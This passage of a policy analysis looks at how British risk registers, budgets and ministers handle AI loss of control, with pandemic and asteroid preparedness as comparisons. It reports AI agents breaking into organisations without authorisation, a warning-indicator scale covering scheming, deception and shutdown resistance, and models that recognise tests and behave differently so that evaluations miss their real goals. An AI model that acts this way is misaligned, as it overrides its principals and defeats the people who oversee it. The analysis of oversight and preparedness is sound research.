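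These were partial losses of control. The agents did things on other people's computers that nobody had authorised, but people could still stop them, and no reports describe deaths or damage anywhere near the level of a national emergency. Officials can now base the likelihood of this milder kind of event on recorded cases. Agents had broken into at least five organisations in about half a year, so if a register had an entry for "an AI agent enters a real organisation's systems without permission", its likelihood would belong in the top band, though its impact score would be low on present evidence.

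Permanent loss of control still has no precedent. No known system has kept operating after its developer tried to stop it, or sustained itself for long outside its developer's reach. The five breaches were much smaller events and do not count as cases of the catastrophe.

These incidents should still move the estimate somewhat, because they bear on the reasons experts gave for it. Some sceptics had argued that AI systems would lack the necessary abilities, but the agents broke into a technology company. Others had relied on monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Yet Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice the Medicare intrusion. The sceptics can still argue, with good reason, that the agents were pursuing a narrow aim connected with a test, and that going unnoticed for a while is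 much easier than surviving a determined effort to remove them.

How much the breaches should raise the estimate depends on how much more likely they were in a world heading for permanent loss of control than in one that was not. Suppose an official had put the chance of such a loss within five years at 0.5 per cent. If the breaches were twice as likely in the first world, the estimate should rise to just under 1 per cent, which leaves the British score at 2. If they were five times as likely, it should rise to about 2.5 per cent, which scores 3. Someone who thinks that clumsy agents would cause such breaches in either world should hardly change the estimate. Most of the official documents that describe loss of control as hypothetical date from before the summer, so they do not address how much the breaches should change it.

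### Watching for signs instead of estimating

Intelligence agencies have long had to warn of attacks whose probability they cannot calculate. They list what an enemy would have to do beforehand, such as moving fuel and field hospitals towards a border, and watch for those steps. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply this method to AI. In their terms, an "indicator" is a behaviour that could signal a coming loss of control, and an "indication" is a documented case of that behaviour.

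Their seven indicators are scheming (covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate), manipulation of people, deception, resistance to shutdown or correction, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation, and a gradual drift away from intended behaviour. By February 2026 they had found indications of all seven in experiments, academic research or systems in use. They then grade the overall situation:

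| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections fail and harm is widespread |

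An official can assign a level without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Two experts who put that probability at 0.1 per cent and 20 per cent could still agree that the world had moved from level 1 to level 2, and agree in advance on what the government should do at level 3. The method is therefore a reasonable substitute for a likelihood score for deciding when to act.

Applying the scale still requires a lot of judgement, as the breaches of 2026 show. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, which suggests level 1, but the victim was a real company. Taken together with the other breaches, it might count as a consistent pattern, which suggests level 3. The executive summary lists four signs of level 4 without specifying whether one is enough. If one is enough, measurable harm to a single company would put the world at level 4, one step below a breakdown of control, which seems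 too high. A government that adopted the scale would have to settle these points beforehand, or officials would argue about the level instead of the probability.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use one probability, arguing that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a national security priority. They offer this as a threshold for action and don't specify a period, but the likelihood score depends heavily on the period. A 5 per cent chance within five years would score 4 on the British scale, the same as a pandemic, but if spread evenly over 78 years it would be about 0.33 per cent in five years and score 2.

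*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats the ability and tendency of AI systems to undermine control as early warnings of loss of control. It calls for developers and governments to agree on thresholds for such abilities, with specific action required once tests show that a model has crossed one. It also acknowledges that assessing loss of control is "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", and recommends tracking preconditions such as resistance to shutdown and the ability to replicate without help.

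Crude early signs can still be useful. The contributors cite a study of an internet forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of emotional dependence on the chatbot rose sharply nearly six months before journalists reported the problem. Anyone counting those posts would have had that much warning without estimating any probability.

The method works less well on AI models that can tell when they are being tested and behave differently, as some now do. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Apollo Research found so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's real goals. An army would struggle to hide all its tanks, but a model that behaved well in every test would produce no indications, and observers could not tell whether it was safe or just good at spotting tests. The contributors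 therefore treat the worst behaviour that testers find as a minimum for what a model might do. A rise in the warning level is still informative, but a low level is less reassuring than it seems.

A minister also cannot use indicators to decide whether to spend the next £10 million on AI or on flood defences, because floods have no equivalent levels. The value of indicators depends on setting the trigger early enough for people to complete the response. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and OpenAI identified its agents as the probable attackers a week after it ended. A response that waited for a developer to confirm that its agents were out of control would have started after the attack was over.

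## What a ranking brought in money for pandemics and asteroids

A risk register is supposed to help ministers choose between dangers as different as AI and floods. According to the National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), the Cabinet Office says the government uses the classified National Security Risk Assessment to help set priorities in its spending reviews. If that worked well, the top-ranked danger should have been among those the government had prepared for best.

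Pandemic influenza has been Britain's top risk without a malicious cause since the first public register in 2008. The government bought drugs, held exercises and drafted a law, but most of its pandemic plans were inadequate when a different virus arrived in 2020. A large asteroid impact, by contrast, is so improbable that it would come near the bottom of any ranking by likelihood, yet the United States spends many times more on the danger than it did in 2009. NASA got that money without a high rank, though Congress had given it a specific task.

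### What the influenza entry bought

Much of the British money went on medicine. Between 2006 and 2013 the Department of Health spent about £560 million on antiviral drugs for a flu pandemic, £424 million of it on Tamiflu, according to a 2013 National Audit Office report. Some of this spending came before the first public register, when governments were worried about bird flu, so the ranking can't have prompted all of it. Tamiflu was useless against Covid-19 because it blocks an enzyme that coronaviruses don't have.

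The flu stockpile of masks, gloves and other protective equipment was more useful. Health workers drew on it in 2020, although it had no gowns. In June 2019, a government advisory group had recommended buying them, but officials had not done so by the time the pandemic began.

The government also rehearsed for pandemics. Officials revised their plans after Winter Willow, a large simulation in 2007. In Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, about 950 people from ministries, the health service and local emergency services acted out the seventh week of a severe flu pandemic. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a pandemic that severe. The exercise led to a draft Pandemic Influenza Bill, which officials used as the basis for the Coronavirus Act. Parliament passed the Act in under a week in March 2020.

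The entry also reached local planners. The National Audit Office found that all 38 local resilience forums in England had listed an influenza pandemic as a significant risk, and that 24 had noted it could disrupt businesses, supply chains or emergency services. The Department for Work and Pensions ran a desktop flu exercise in 2018 and had a list of steps to take if 10, 25 or 50 per cent of its staff were absent. No comparable local or departmental preparation for losing control of an AI system is publicly known.

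### What the top rank did not buy

The ranking had much less effect outside the health department. The auditors read the 17 main departments' top-level risk registers from the second half of 2019. Only the Department of Health and Social Care had a specific entry for a pandemic or infectious disease. Five others had a broader entry that would cover one, such as "external threat". The remaining 11 listed only things a pandemic might cause, such as staff sickness or a fall in income.

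In the 2019 national assessment, officials warned that a flu-type pandemic could disrupt education, food supplies, transport and finance. But the government departments that would have to deal with these consequences had no detailed plans for managing the disruption to schools, supporting people who could not work, or shielding those most at risk from the virus.

A cross-government group reviewed the pandemic plans in February and March 2020 and rated 82 per cent of them as unable to meet the demands of a real incident. Only 9 of 76 plans mostly or fully considered what to do if a supplier or delivery partner failed. Organisations had known since Exercise Winter Willow, 13 years earlier, that they needed to coordinate their plans with their partners' plans.

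The National Audit Office gives several reasons why nobody had fixed this. The Cabinet Office's emergency-planning secretariat could press departments, but it had no authority to check formally whether their plans would work. Ministers had also never agreed how much harm from a pandemic they were willing to accept, so officials had no standard for when they had prepared enough.

The secretariat assigned 56 of its 94 full-time posts to preparing for a no-deal Brexit, and the government paused other emergency work. Officials said that some departments became better at handling crises as a result. But pandemic planning lost staff, even though a pandemic was the top natural hazard on the register. Ministers expected Brexit within months, while no one knew when a pandemic would come. An AI entry would have to compete with such urgent problems too, and would probably rank lower than a pandemic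 did.

By July 2021 the government's Covid-19 measures had an estimated lifetime cost of £370 billion. If another pandemic that expensive had a 5 per cent chance of occurring within five years, the bottom of the official range, its expected cost would be £3.7 billion a year. Preparations that cut this by a tenth would be worth £370 million a year, whereas the antiviral stockpile had cost about £80 million a year. The calculation is crude because nobody knows how much better planning would have saved, and it leaves out the deaths.

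### One scenario for each disease

The 2017 register had two disease entries, and Covid-19 fitted neither. For pandemic influenza, officials expected up to half the population to have symptoms and between 20,000 and 750,000 people to die. For emerging infectious diseases, they expected several thousand people to fall ill and up to 100 to die. Covid-19 was an emerging infectious disease, but it killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

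Officials misjudged the impact of emerging diseases, not their likelihood. They had put both entries in the same high-likelihood category, and had raised the likelihood score for emerging diseases after Ebola and Zika. But scientists expected diseases like Ebola to die out quickly, as they had before, so the government planned for influenza and for diseases that kill a large share of the people who catch them. It had no plan for a disease that was less deadly than Ebola but spread widely through people without symptoms. The Cabinet Office told the National Audit Office that scientists had considered such a disease less likely than the other two.

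A danger can therefore be at the top of a register while there is no plan for the version of it that happens. MPs nearly spotted this problem in 2016, when a select committee complained that "emerging infectious diseases" was too broad a category to prepare for. It recommended separate categories, including one for respiratory diseases. The government agreed, but the 2017 register kept the single broad entry and only mentioned the separate categories. An entry called "loss of control" could fail in the same way if its scenario were an escaped agent that engineers catch within a week.

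The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised officials for relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. Planners had largely accepted the huge number of infections in the pandemic scenario and concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. They had given too little thought to stopping the disease from spreading, which would have required mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine. The inquiry wanted officials to assess a wider range of scenarios, consider prevention as well as consequences, and look at risks over a longer period.

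The Cabinet Office had defended the old method to a House of Lords committee in 2020, arguing that planning against one version of a risk is easier than planning against several. Looking only two years ahead also reduces uncertainty, which makes detailed scenarios possible. Both choices help emergency planners, but they leave out uncertainty that matters when ministers decide what to prevent.

That committee, on risk assessment and risk planning, published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. The report called for the country to build a general ability to cope with any kind of emergency, and proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. Like the "no regrets" policies from the Ottawa workshop, this ability would be useful however likely loss of control is.

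The government accepted much of the inquiry's criticism and some of its remedies. In an implementation update, the UK Government (2025) promised to review how the national assessment could refer to additional scenarios "more prominently", which is a weaker commitment than moving away from the single scenario. Officials also began planning to use red teams, which look for weaknesses in a plan. The inquiry had wanted to abolish the system in which one department leads on each of the largest emergencies. The government kept that system but made the Cabinet Office joint leader on all of these emergencies.

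The most interesting change for AI is a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering, in which officials will look at how well the country could respond to a broader range of scenarios, as well as their impact. Loss of control could be one of those scenarios even without an agreed likelihood. The government also scheduled a national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, for autumn 2025 and a large exercise every year from 2026 to 2030. One of the annual exercises could use an AI scenario, although the update does not mention a plan to do so.

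Peers were still dissatisfied in November 2026. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* calls current plans largely out of date because they deal with single emergencies, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, rather than several that happen together or trigger each other. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) lists the committee's main recommendations, including a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a chief resilience officer, and sustainable funding for local resilience forums. In 2021, the forums' only dedicated funding came from a one-year pilot, although every forum had a pandemic in its register.

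Despite the pandemic's high rank, the last British antibiotics factory closed in 2025, The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026) reports. Antibiotics matter in a flu pandemic because many of the people who die are killed by bacterial infections that antibiotics can treat.

The Cabinet Office replied to the peers by citing more than £1 billion of investment in pandemic security, according to London Loves Business' *'Britain is dangerously exposed'*. The article does not give the period covered, so the sum is hard to compare with earlier spending. If most of it is new since 2020, it was due more to Covid-19 than to the ranking, which had hardly changed.

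### How asteroids got a budget

RAND puts the frequency of country-devastating asteroids at about one in 100,000 years. That implies a chance of about 0.005 per cent within five years, one fortieth of the upper limit of Britain's lowest likelihood band. A strike on Britain itself is less likely still, because the country covers about one two-thousandth of the Earth's surface. British officials normally include a risk only if its annual likelihood is at least 1 in 100,000, so a direct hit would fall far short of the threshold.

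In the 1990s the US Congress pressed NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005 extended the task to 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres across and gave NASA until 2020.

For several years, funding fell short of the task. NASA's spending on near-Earth objects rose from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, its inspector general reported in September 2014, but a single official still ran the programme with hardly any staff. Astronomers had found about 95 per cent of the largest asteroids but only about 10 per cent of those 140 metres or more across, and the inspector general expected NASA to miss the deadline.

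NASA set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, and its planetary defence budget rose to about $50 million that year and about $150 million in 2019. The White House requested more than $250 million for 2025. Much of the recent money is for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope built to finish the survey. NASA has committed to launching it by June 2028 at a cost of about $1.2 billion. NASA also tested a defence in September 2022, when its DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. The mission cost a little over $300 million.

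These sums are modest for NASA, since $150 million was about 0.7 per cent of its 2019 budget. But they are remarkable for a danger not confirmed to have killed anyone in recorded history.

Scientists can measure how often asteroids hit Earth by counting asteroids and dating craters. Asteroid defence also has a named owner and a task whose progress anyone can check. Astronomers have now found a little under half of the estimated 25,000 near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across. NASA is therefore years behind schedule, and Congress can use the count to see exactly how far behind it is.

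Searching for asteroids also reduces the danger in a way that a treasury can understand. Once astronomers find an asteroid, they can calculate its path for decades ahead. If they have found 95 per cent of the large ones and none of those is on course for the Earth, the chance of being surprised by one that size falls by roughly 95 per cent.

Pandemics had the first two of these advantages. There were four flu pandemics between 1918 and 2009, which gives a rough frequency, and the health department was responsible for the risk. But officials had no equivalent of the asteroid count, because nobody had decided what share of hospitals, schools or suppliers needed a working plan by what date. As a result, nobody could say how far behind preparations were until the review of 2020. This suggests that having a countable task helped asteroid defence more than the estimate of likelihood did, although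 two cases can't prove it.

The asteroid money has other explanations. The budget grew partly because the Obama administration wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, and NASA needed to find a suitable one. The request to double spending to $40 million came in April 2013, two months after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. Asteroids also interest scientists for their own sake, and one agency can do most of the work without persuading hospitals or electricity companies to cooperate. Even with the mandate, NASA proposed in 2022 to cut NEO Surveyor's budget and delay the telescope by two years to pay for other missions.

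Loss of control has no measured frequency and won't have one soon. The other two advantages depend on political decisions. A government could name an owner for the risk this year. It could also set measurable targets, such as a tested emergency disconnection procedure in 90 per cent of large data centres. But progress towards such a target would be less reassuring than the asteroid survey, because the number of asteroids hardly changes during the search, whereas developers keep building new AI systems.

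### Advice that comes too late

Auditors have found weaknesses elsewhere in the British government similar to those in its preparation for pandemics. The National Audit Office's *Risk management in government* (2026), published on 18 November, concludes that most of the recent progress has been in tools, frameworks and processes. Departments vary widely in how far they use risk management to make decisions.

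According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), 58 per cent of the risk professionals the auditors surveyed said they were usually brought in too late to shape decisions. Only 47 per cent said their organisation's risk appetite (the amount of risk it has decided to accept) informed its decisions. In June 2026, most departments reported that more than half of their principal risks were outside the limits they had set.

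The 58 per cent may be too high, because risk professionals have an interest in saying that people should consult them sooner. It is harder to dismiss the auditors' own finding of "limited evidence of major decisions or organizational direction changing" in response to what risk professionals had said. The auditors also noted that the heads of risk teams are often too junior to attend the meetings where senior officials make decisions. A shortage of chief risk officers is not the main problem, since government now has more than twice as many as it had ten years ago.

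The British Library's experience shows that an accurate entry in a risk register does not protect an organisation if the repair comes too late. Its managers knew that giving more outside companies access to its computer systems was dangerous, and they had planned changes, but hackers broke in before the library made them.

Solar storms are a closer comparison with loss of control. Severe space weather could damage power grids and satellites, and it has its own entry in the national register. New Power's *Government could do more to prepare for space weather effects, says NAO* reports that roles and responsibilities for managing it remain unclear. The government has not said what level of damage it would accept. The energy department ran three discussion exercises in 2024, but nobody has run a full simulation with local responders. The National Audit Office wants the Department for Science,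 Innovation and Technology to review the arrangements by the end of 2026. The same department keeps the loss-of-control scenarios, so moving them to the national register might not by itself produce a better plan.

### Why unlikely disasters are hard to fund

Politicians may neglect preparation because it wins few votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009), compared county results in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, although the paper estimated that each dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in future damage. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief and less than $200 million a year on preparation.

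Voters may have been indifferent to preparation or simply unaware of it, since a relief cheque is easier to notice than a stronger culvert. County results can't show which. The study covers familiar disasters such as storms and floods, so the $15 figure can't be used to estimate the return on preparing for an AI incident. Politicians would probably have even less incentive to prepare for a danger that voters have never experienced, though they sometimes fund such preparations anyway, as they have with asteroid defence.

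Psychologists have looked for a second cause in how people handle small probabilities. In 1977, Paul Slovic and colleagues had participants play games in which drawing a particular ball from an urn meant a loss, and let them buy insurance first. Some losses were rare and large and others were common and small, but the expected loss was the same. Standard economic theory predicts that cautious people will be keenest to insure against the rare, large loss. The participants were keener to insure against the common, small one, as if a small enough chance were not worth thinking about.

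In a 1993 study by Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey, participants bid real money for insurance in a laboratory auction. When the chance of a loss was 1 per cent, some people bid nothing or almost nothing, others bid much more than the expected loss, and hardly anyone bid close to the average. A cabinet divided in this way could easily swing between ignoring a danger and overspending on it, depending on who attended the meeting.

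When Susan Laury, Melayne McInnes and Todd Swarthout repeated the comparison in 2009 with larger real losses, however, participants bought more insurance against the rarer, more expensive ones. People may therefore neglect small probabilities mainly when the stakes are imaginary or trivial. All these experiments involve individuals protecting their own money, whereas a treasury has analysts to multiply the probability of a loss by its size. The experiments are therefore better evidence about voters and busy ministers than about the officials who advise those ministers.

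How officials present a small probability also affects how people judge it. Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman (2001) asked people to judge the safety of a chemical plant. Some read that the annual chance of a fatal accident was 1 in 100,000, others 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Their judgements barely differed, even though the largest figure was a hundred times the smallest. People could tell the risks apart only when the researchers gave them detailed comparisons with more familiar dangers. A register that puts everything below 0.2 per cent in one band does not help readers distinguish between those risks.

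People can take a small risk more seriously when it is stated over a longer period. In a 1978 study of seat belts, Slovic and colleagues told one group of drivers the tiny risk of a single car journey and another group the risk over a lifetime of driving, which included a one-in-three chance of a disabling injury. Ten per cent of the first group said they expected to wear a seat belt more often, compared with 39 per cent of the second. The study measured intentions rather than actual seat belt use, but British officials could try stating risks over longer periods at no cost. If the risk stays constant, a 5–25 per cent chance of a pandemic within five years is a 23–76 per cent chance within 25.

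## Attention and money for loss of control since 2023

Since 2023 British ministers have funded an institute that studies the most capable AI models, and in 2026 they funded a unit to deal with rogue AI agents, although the public risk register has no known acute entry for loss of control. So far this is more like the case of asteroids in the United States, which got a budget without a high rank, than that of influenza in Britain, which ranked highest but lacked adequate plans.

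Most of the identifiable money went to finding out what AI systems can do. Planning for loss of control came later and received much less.

### From a taskforce to the 2026 Budget

In April 2023 the British government promised an initial £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. At first it was meant as much to help the country build and adopt such models as to make them safe. It had become the Frontier AI Taskforce by September, when its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, testified to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). That November it became the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI).

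The June 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240 million. DSIT (2025) later published yearly figures of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, "to maintain current operations". As of October 2025, the government planned to cut the institute's yearly funding by 9 per cent in cash terms from 2026/27, and by more after inflation, while the models it tested were improving quickly.

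A year later the Budget added £120 million, which pays for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement does not give a period for the spending. If ministers spread the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI's budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year.

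The same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). This is the clearest example so far of British spending on responding to at least partial loss of control.

| Sum | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | The 2023 taskforce | Initial funding |
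| £66 million | AISI | 2025/26 |
| £240 million | AISI | 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| £120 million | Addition to AISI's budget | Not stated |
| £27 million | The Alignment Project, including partners' money | Total by February 2026 |
| £40 million | National Agentic Security Unit | Unclear |
| £210 million | Cyber defences of the public sector | Unclear |

The last sum, £210 million, is for the Government Cyber Action Plan of early 2026. City AM's *Labour pencils £210m cyber plan to curb escalating attacks* describes the core of the plan as a new Government Cyber Unit that coordinates cyber risk management and incident response. According to the UK government, the money also pays for minimum standards and hands-on support for public bodies.

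The £210 million is hard to compare with AISI's funding because no period is given for it. Spread over four years, it would be £52.5 million a year, a little less than AISI was due to get before the Budget. Spent in a single year, it would be three and a half times what AISI was due to get.

### The share that goes to loss of control

The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as people intend. In February 2026, the institute announced the first 60 projects and said new partners had brought total funding to £27 million.

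The £27 million fund is equal to about 11 per cent of AISI's four-year allocation, but taxpayers provided less than that because partners paid for part of it. AISI's own staff also study loss of control, and no published figure separates spending on that research from spending on other work, such as testing whether a model helps people build biological weapons. The share of AISI's allocation that goes to loss of control could therefore be much larger than outsiders can identify.

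The Budget is easier to divide up. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association, counts at least £415 million for AI security. Of this, £165 million is for biosecurity, £130 million for two cyber-defence schemes and £120 million for AISI. About 71 per cent thus goes to protection from pathogens and cyberattacks. (The association's list leaves out the £40 million for the agentic unit.)

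Funding for cyber defence also addresses part of the loss-of-control risk, because an escaped agent breaks in through the same unpatched software as a criminal. It would have helped against most of the breaches of summer 2026, but would do much less about a system that its own developer could no longer correct.

AISI is nevertheless well funded by international standards. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. That ratio fits the £60 million a year planned for AISI before the Budget, so it probably leaves out the new money.

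### What ministers said from July to December 2026

The Cabinet Office published *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on national preparedness, alongside the new risk register on 14 July. The plan's paragraph on AI covers risks to the economy, jobs and social trust, cyberattacks on supply chains, and deepfakes. In it, the government promises to "continue to explore the challenges". The paragraph doesn't mention AI systems escaping control. The attack on Hugging Face had ended only the day before the plan came out.

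By the autumn, ministers were talking about AI differently. Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. On 9 September, Burnham told the Commons that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep the country safe. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, he was answering a question about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. AISI is the best-funded institute of its kind in the world, but it can test only the models it has access to.

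In his first speech in the new role, on 12 October, Narayan said that after the Medicare breach in Australia it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain's own cyber defences would be breached. He was unusually frank about likelihood for a minister, but he meant an intrusion, which a criminal could also carry out, rather than a permanent loss of control.

He also announced that the government would "now develop robust ways" of responding to incidents involving AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026). Officials would look at how to contain such incidents and support the people affected. AISI had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the Trump administration lifted its block on foreign testers.

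Accounts of the speech differ on whether the government committed to amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the bill "will" be amended to protect organisations from loss-of-control risks. Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* reports that the government is considering whether to strengthen the bill, including for cases in which AI systems evade human oversight.

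Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, also read the promises as tentative. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she pointed out that ministers would "consider" stronger protections, "explore" changes to the bill and "look at" reporting of near misses. She saw "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even incident reporting might apply only to the victims, not the AI companies.

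Later announcements addressed part of this criticism. The Budget gave the response work £40 million, and on 30 November the government said it would pass the bill. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* explains that the bill requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, raises fines, and covers data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These duties apply to operators of essential services and their suppliers, but Burnham "asked" AI developers to be transparent and responsible, so Polo's complaint that they had no new obligation still stood.

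Burnham was speaking that day to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He warned that the world was near a tipping point at which AI could improve itself with little or no human involvement, and he cited a letter from AISI. Newspapers reported the warning on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's main conclusion, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AISI said it believed this but remained "highly uncertain". It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

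The letter is the most direct official British statement on the danger so far. Although the published passages contain no estimate of its probability, Burnham responded to the letter. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 countries to agree in November 2027.

### The money came before the entry

Funding came before inclusion in official risk documents, so inclusion doesn't appear to have brought in the money. AI first appeared in the National Risk Register in August 2023, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023), over three months after the government promised £100 million for the taskforce. The 2025 Spending Review settled AISI's budget in June, a month before the Chronic Risks Analysis came out.

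The register's wording on AI also hardly changed while the institute grew. The 2025 edition repeated the phrase and the two examples the government used in 2023.

So a danger can get funding without an acute entry in the public register. The release of ChatGPT and the plans for the Bletchley summit better explain the 2023 funding, and the agents' breaches better explain some of the 2026 funding. AISI's planned budget had been falling slightly until then. Lobbying may have helped too, since techUK had asked for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury. The classified assessment may also have covered AI before the public one did, in which case ministers could have been responding to an entry nobody outside had seen.

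The classification may explain more about what the money bought. British officials study chronic risks and write emergency plans for acute ones. Britain has had a research institute on advanced AI since 2023 but announced a response unit only in 2026. Another possible reason for the delay is that no AI agent had broken into anything important in 2023, so it made sense to find out what the models could do before planning for it. This reason is less convincing for the third year than for the first year or two.

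### What an acute entry would add

An acute entry would give the danger a lead department, though it is not clear which department would lead on a rogue agent. Narayan, the security minister Dan Jarvis and the cyber minister Baroness Lloyd share the work of finding weak points in government systems. The culture department, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI are developing the response to agent incidents.

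The new agentic unit could become the obvious place to call, but it has no known power to order a data centre to go offline. If an agent got into a hospital's systems from a commercial data centre, three or four organisations would have a claim to be in charge.

A register entry would also bring loss of control into the government's planning assumptions, which set out the reasonable worst cases that officials prepare for. The Cabinet Office reports that in 2026 officials checked 23 response capabilities against these assumptions and, for the first time, had a dedicated team challenge the results. The assumptions are unlikely to cover an AI system that spreads before officials can meet.

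Exercises mostly follow the assumptions. The UK government plans to hold its biggest home defence exercise in decades, Albiston Shadow, in 2027, with ministers and hundreds of officials responding to simulated cyberattacks and other threats, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems*. A rogue AI agent could easily be added to such a scenario, but no plan to include one is publicly known.

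Local preparation has the same gap. Since September 2024, officials have been assessing how well local resilience forums could cope with particular emergencies. The assessments do not cover AI, though their subjects include animal disease, fuel shortages, cyberattacks, telecoms failures, floods and the loss of water, gas or electricity.

Narayan's wording is perhaps the best evidence that response plans were missing or weak, because a government that already had robust ways of responding would not need to develop them "now". The government also thought that serious agent incidents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies its existing mechanisms were built for. In August, after the first disclosures, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer at the NCSC, had called for "clear plans for responding when the unexpected happens" and warned that detecting incidents afterwards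 would not be enough.

This evidence is limited because some plans may be secret, and AISI counted "government preparedness" among its areas of work in 2025. An entry in the register would not guarantee good plans, as the pandemic showed. Burnham's committee could also name a lead department, order an exercise and write to the local forums next month without changing the register.

The register makes these tasks routine, whoever is prime minister, whereas a committee depends on its chair staying interested. Now is a convenient time for a change because the government is reviewing the method of the classified assessment, partly so that it can consider several scenarios for one risk. It will apply the results from 2027.

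### The argument over the label

People in Britain argue about the two practices that the word "wildcard" usually stands for, but hardly ever about the word itself. These practices are discussing an extreme danger without estimating its likelihood and leaving it out of the plans for ordinary emergencies.

The organisers of the Ottawa workshop made the case for the first practice when they chose extreme scenarios without forecasting any of them. British ministers rely on something similar. In a Lords debate on superintelligent AI in January 2026, the minister said AISI would continue to "scan the horizon" so that its research concentrated on the most critical risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). That work can start before anyone agrees on a probability, which is an advantage when experts differ so widely on the danger.

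Critics reply that studying a danger can become a substitute for acting on it. In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians called for stricter rules on AI. One of the leading figures, the former environment minister Lord Goldsmith, complained that governments were far behind the companies. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that the science department answered that existing regulators already covered AI and that its framework could keep pace. Ten months later the government was considering legal changes to deal with loss of control, which suggests that the framework had not kept pace.

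That exchange was about regulation, though, and it is harder to show that the label itself caused any delay. No minister is known to have postponed a measure on the grounds that loss of control was unlikely. Ministers had other reasons to wait, including pressure from Washington and the hope of attracting AI companies.

The defence of the second practice is that a register should contain only what responders can plan for. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, said the government and its partners could use the 2023 edition to "put robust plans in place and be ready for anything". Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser, praised its detail on response and recovery. The Labour MP Darren Jones criticised it, writing that AI was "barely mentioned", that ministers "don't know what to do" about it, and that the prime minister should set up a committee on the subject.

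By July 2026 Jones was chief secretary to the prime minister and spoke for the government when the new register came out, warning about criminals using AI for cyberattacks. By September he had left the government and was calling for an international treaty on superintelligence. He may have had little say over the entries, but his case suggests that loss of control is left out of the register for some reason other than a lack of concern among ministers. A likely reason is the register's method, which requires an owner and a plausible scenario for each risk.

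Dowden's argument holds for an irreversible loss of control, which no ambulance service can prepare for. It has become hard to defend for a recoverable one, because the government has given a unit £40 million to respond to rogue agents and so evidently believes that responders can plan for them.

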